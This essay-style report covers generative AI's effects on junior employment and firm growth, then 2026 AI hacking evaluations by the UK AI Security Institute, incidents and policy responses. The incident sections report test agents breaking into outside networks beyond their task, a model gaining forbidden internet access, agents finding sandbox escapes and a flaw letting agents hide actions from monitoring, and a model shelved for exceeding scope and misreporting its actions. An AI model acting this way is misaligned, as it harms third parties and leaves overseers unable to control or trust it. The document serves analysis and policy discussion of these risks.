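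Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, since the spread of generative AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. In an August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline, and the researchers found no widespread displacement.

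AI may replace codified knowledge, the kind people learn from books and courses, more easily than the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. This would fit with the trial at Microsoft and Accenture, where less experienced developers gained most from AI. But AI can also let experienced workers finish the work themselves, so their employer doesn't need to hire a beginner.

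Other causes may explain part of the gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and beginners are the easiest group to stop hiring. Comparing workers within the same firm doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because a company that had hired too many programmers could cut their numbers while keeping its other young staff. The gap grew steadily after the hiring boom ended, which makes AI a more plausible cause but does not prove it.

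Evidence from Denmark points to smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they found no significant effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. This is consistent with the American result, because averages across whole occupations can hide a loss among beginners, and existing employees' pay and hours do not show whether firms are hiring fewer new people.

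If employers do hire fewer beginners, the harm may appear later. Experienced developers gained much of their tacit knowledge through years of simple work under supervision. A firm that stops offering this work saves money now but depends on other firms to train its future experts.

### Whether faster adopters gain more

Comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't will usually favour the users, because firms with more money, data and skilled staff are more likely to adopt it. Suppose adopters grew by 5% a year before they had AI and 6% afterwards, while other firms grew by 2% and then 3%. A survey taken afterwards would show adopters growing twice as fast, but both groups sped up by one percentage point, so AI would have made no difference. A useful study has to measure firms before and after adoption, as Damron did with cotton mills, or find a reason for adoption unrelated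 to a firm's strength.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Babina and colleagues (2024) measured AI investment by the number of skilled AI workers a firm employed. To separate the effect of AI from the firm's general quality, they used its links to universities with strong AI research. Firms that invested more grew faster, largely by creating new products, and the largest firms gained most. The data end before large language models were widely used, when using AI usually meant hiring specialists, so they don't show what a firm gains by buying a chatbot.

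McElheran and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, followed American manufacturers using Census Bureau data. Productivity fell at first after firms adopted AI, most of all at older firms. Early adopters that got past this decline later grew faster than similar firms. The initial loss suggests that firms had to change how they worked, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. But the later comparison again favours stronger firms, since those that AI damaged most may have closed or stopped using it.

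The history of aircraft carriers suggests that adopting a technology early matters less than learning to use it well. Similarly, companies that redesign work around AI may gain more than those that simply buy it first. McKinsey's flat profit figure is consistent with this but can't confirm it. No published study yet follows comparable firms before and after they adopted the agents of 2026, so the claim that the fastest adopters will win is still a forecast.

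## AI agents that break into networks: how laboratories and governments responded in 2026

Attackers can skip the slow stages of adoption that hold companies back, so hacking can change faster than office work. In 2026 AI agents broke into computer networks. Some belonged to AI laboratories, which were testing them and had not meant them to attack anyone outside the test. Unknown attackers used others against governments. The laboratories responded by pausing some of their work within days or weeks. Governments relied mostly on advice, voluntary agreements and laws they had drafted before the attacks.

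### What the British tests measured

Some of the most detailed public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023 that tests advanced models, often before their release. In one of its two kinds of test, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. In the other, called a cyber range, it has to move through a simulated company network in many steps.

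The small tests yield a time horizon like METR's, but for a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes of a human expert's time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the estimated trend changed. In November 2025 AISI thought the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut that to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the two estimates imply growth of

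2^(12 / 8) ≈ 2.8 times

2^(12 / 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a new trend, partly because its tests had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could estimate time horizons for the best models only by limiting how much text they could process on each task, because without the limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate one.

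Human experts had been timed on only about a third of the tasks, and AISI used experts' estimates for the rest. Still, the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

The first range to attract wide attention, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and was also the first model to solve a second range.

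These networks had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. According to Epoch AI, they argued that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is a reasonable answer to alarm about the release of one model, but it is weaker evidence about what a model can do, because a company's safeguards may stop customers from using its abilities.

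### A test that took five months to build

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Its defences are stronger than those of The Last Ones, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers planted no route for a model to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

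AISI published these results on December 1, 2026:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI released the two Astra models about eleven weeks apart, and the median time fell by 64% from the first to the second.

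The test was still easier than a real attack in several respects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's own reservations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection but nobody watching it, some standard defences were off, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper.

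The size of the jump is hard to judge. A range with a single goal gives only a pass or a fail, so a moderate improvement can turn failure in every run into success in every run. Graded tests show a smaller change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

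### Which assumptions failed

The Zero Energy test took five months to build and gave useful information about the best models only once, although testers had assumed that a hard test would stay useful. Testers had also assumed they could keep the agents inside the test. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, which it reported in August, agents took "sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task", according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest evaluations and had resumed most of its testing by October 1.

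Defenders had counted on attacks being slow and expensive. A skilled person who can break into a well-run network costs far more than $168, and most companies could expect few such people to target them. The NCSC now advises organizations to fix serious weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. But the same defensive skills are still useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who recommended using passkeys, protecting administrators' accounts, keeping tested backups and taking old systems offline. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. An office that approves software updates at a monthly meeting knows how to install them, but its routine is too slow to fix serious weaknesses within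 hours.

Regulators face a different difficulty. Rules about a model usually depend on it staying the same after it is assessed, but Mythos Preview became markedly better at AISI's ranges between two versions with the same name. Computer-crime laws also generally depend on what a person intended, so they fit badly when an agent being tested breaks into a stranger's network that its operators never told it to enter.

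### The incidents

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers around the world. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August, METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. OpenAI then searched its records more widely. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

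Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also breached three organizations during badly configured tests that went back to April.

Victims did not always learn of break-ins quickly. In June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later.

Attacks on governments followed in the autumn. The European Commission detected one on October 22 and took several applications offline. Its spokesman said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool (Infosecurity Magazine, *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*, 2026). In late November an attack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to shut down online services, but it kept paying benefits. Canada's foreign ministry found a breach in the system that issues export permits.

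| What happened | Date in 2026 | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gains access to Medicare portal | June | Australian government hears of it | 84 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face ends | July 13 | OpenAI attributes it to its own agents, July 20 | 7 days |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet during training | September 20 | OpenAI resumes training, October 1 | 11 days |
| Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | 50 days |
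| European Commission detects attack | October 22 | Commission confirms it publicly, November 19 | 28 days |
| Canada finds breach | November 25 | Government discloses it, November 30 | 5 days |
| British benefits services go offline | November 26 or 27 | Prime minister calls the attack AI-enabled, November 30 | 3 or 4 days |

The evidence that AI mattered is weaker for the later attacks. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham inferred AI's involvement from the speed and nature of the activity and gave no further detail. His office was more cautious. According to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), Canada did not link its case to the British or European ones.

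If the officials are right, these attacks still had little to do with the models that solved Zero Energy. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) says the agency found attackers exploiting known weaknesses with methods ordinary criminals already had. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This was an abrupt change in how people used tools anyone could get, whereas the laboratories' own incidents came from far more capable agents that few outsiders could have used.

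### What the laboratories did

Axios reported that in August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28 and held back some smaller ones after that. Anthropic stopped outside testing of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

The September pause began after an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found some, which the company closed before it resumed training.

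One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they had not released a new version, so users remained exposed for months.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what it had done. The decision had a commercial cost, but a brief one, because GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale seven weeks later. AISI had tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, four days before the launch, and the public learned of the Zero Energy result two weeks after the launch.

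### What governments did

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, that requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

Other parts of the act were delayed instead. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took force on July 27 moved the first deadline to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

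The United States relied on companies' promises. On September 29, 78 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord cannot be enforced in court, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves.

California and New York have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law would have helped Australia much, because the reports go to officials in California and New York.

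In September the American and Chinese governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Reuters reported that they would hold the next exchange by November. This was quick compared with the nuclear hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up 18 years after Hiroshima. But a channel helps only if the government using it knows what has happened, and in July OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were responsible.

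Britain acted within days of the attack on its benefits department. Burnham ordered a rapid assessment of every department's defences and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on safeguards, which he calls the Manchester Compact, when Britain leads the group in 2027. Apart from the assessment, most of these measures concern future decisions. A bill on cybersecurity and resilience had yet to pass.

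### How far the tests could move before a deadline

The European postponement gives a sense of how the pace of AI compares with that of law. From July 27, 2026 to December 2, 2027 is about 16.2 months. If AISI's 4.7-month doubling held all that time, the length of hacking task that a model can finish would grow by a factor of

2^(16.2 / 4.7) ≈ 11

The same calculation gives only about fourfold growth with the estimate AISI used in November 2025, a doubling every 8 months. The testers revised that estimate three months later, which nearly tripled the growth a legislator should have planned for.

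The elevenfold figure comes from a trend based on a small number of models, and AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. The best models have already exceeded the curve, which would make eleven too low, while a slowdown would make it too high. The current tests could not confirm the growth because their longest task is 12 hours. A model that finishes tasks eleven times as long is not eleven times as dangerous, particularly against a network with people defending it.

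The calculation also compares a measure of hacking with the deadline for postponed rules that are mainly about decisions affecting people's jobs, schooling and credit. The European rules most relevant to a model that can break into networks came into force on time. The comparison fairly illustrates how much can change during an ordinary legislative delay, but it doesn't show that this delay left Europe open to attack.

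### Slowing development

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said it would make sense to pace development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the industry coordinate its pace. Slower development would give testers time to build the next Zero Energy and defenders time to repair their networks. A short stop can also be useful, since OpenAI found and fixed flaws during the 11-day pause in September.

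The main objection to a pause is that if one company pauses, its rivals benefit. A joint agreement to slow down has the same problem of cheating that defeated early plans for nuclear control. President Trump has promised not to hold the industry back. Slower development would also delay the models that defenders use to find flaws before attackers do.

Capable models also spread beyond the leading companies. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the best closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier on hacking tests, a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, open models will reach the level of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that the measured lag may not apply to the sudden gains of spring 2026. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves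 Britain’s toughest cyber test* (2026) reports a British forecast that similar abilities may appear in open models in 2027.

Pausing therefore makes most sense as a response to the laboratories' own accidents, because the danger comes from training and testing and ends when they do. It would not have stopped the attackers who used a public tool against the European Commission.

### Placing outside evaluators in laboratories

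Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can examine unreleased models and the systems that contain them. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published.

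Evaluators depend on the host company's goodwill. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's assessment of the company's pace, and a company that disliked a report could decline to invite evaluators back. A law could give evaluators the right to enter and to publish, which the voluntary accord does not. Evaluators can also cause harm, as AISI did in its August incident.

Qualified people are also scarce, and most countries have none. Sarosh Nagar and David Eaves of University College London argue that governments often receive technical information months or years out of date. Their *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (2026) suggests setting up offices near the leading companies, experimenting in government laboratories or joining another country's agreement to share information. Rosman (2026), in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*,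 wants South Africa to build its own capacity to evaluate AI. For a country without a leading laboratory, that capacity would be useful mostly for testing models already on sale. Australia could not have used it to discover in June that someone else's agent was inside a government portal.

### Rules triggered by measured capability

A rule can take effect when tests show that a model has a particular ability, rather than on a set date or for a certain type of model. OpenAI's safety framework works this way. Its Critical level for hacking covers, among other cases, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it had already tightened its controls.

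Unlike an ordinary rule, a rule about what a model can do doesn't require anyone to guess when the danger will arrive. The boiler law of 1852, which required yearly pressure tests, had some of the same merit. But it also named the only permitted material, a mistake that a rule about capabilities would avoid.

A boiler that holds at 165 pounds today will very probably hold tomorrow, but a model's score rises with the budget and the supporting software, and the tests become less informative over time. Someone also has to decide what happens when a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and released it in the same week, with safeguards. That may have been reasonable, but the company set the threshold, applied it and decided what followed. AISI's results supported the rating, which was a useful check, but AISI had no power to act on them.

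Some critics object to new rules altogether because they would write a mistaken picture of AI into law. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could do harm if it never comes, for example by concentrating AI in a few companies. If, as Farrell and Shalizi argue, a language model is mainly a way of organizing people, rules that treat it as an independent agent may overlook those people. The economist Philippe Aghion, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, says that too much regulation hinders start-ups more than large firms, although he worries more that institutions will adapt too slowly.

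Regulating early is risky because, as Collingridge pointed out, legislators then know little about what they are regulating. But old laws also rest on assumptions about technology. Nagar and Eaves cite a study of faked images on American social media. Platforms removed the images when people reported a breach of copyright but left them up when people reported a breach of privacy, because the law protected copyright more strongly. Leaving that law unchanged was a choice that harmed people.

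Rules that require companies to report incidents and give testers access carry less of this risk, because they depend on few assumptions about what AI is. Rules that ban a design or license only a few companies need the most caution. An expiry date would help, since legislators would have to re-examine the evidence before renewing them.

### Building resilience

Better defences are useful whichever forecast of AI turns out to be right. They also work against human criminals and don't depend on rivals' agreement. The attacks of autumn 2026 mostly exploited known weaknesses, so following the NCSC's familiar advice would probably have stopped many of them. Haigh cautioned that Zero Energy did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization or get past a capable security team.

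Resilience is expensive, however, and the cost falls on hospitals, councils and small firms that had no part in building the models. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, passes on Drew Breunig's argument from the Mythos Preview results that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays to run it, these defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers do.

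Based on the Zero Energy figures, a company could run the same attack on its own network for a few hundred dollars before anyone else does. Repairing a system costs more, as does replacing one that is too old to repair. The Brotli case adds another kind of delay, because a defender can't install a fix that hasn't been released.

Governments can shorten some of these delays by paying for shared testing, requiring suppliers to issue fixes promptly and retiring their own oldest systems. Nagar and Eaves also recommend that governments collect data on how people use AI and plan for both fast and slow progress. Neither the data nor the plans would have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had to be stopped in the OpenAI test where they started.
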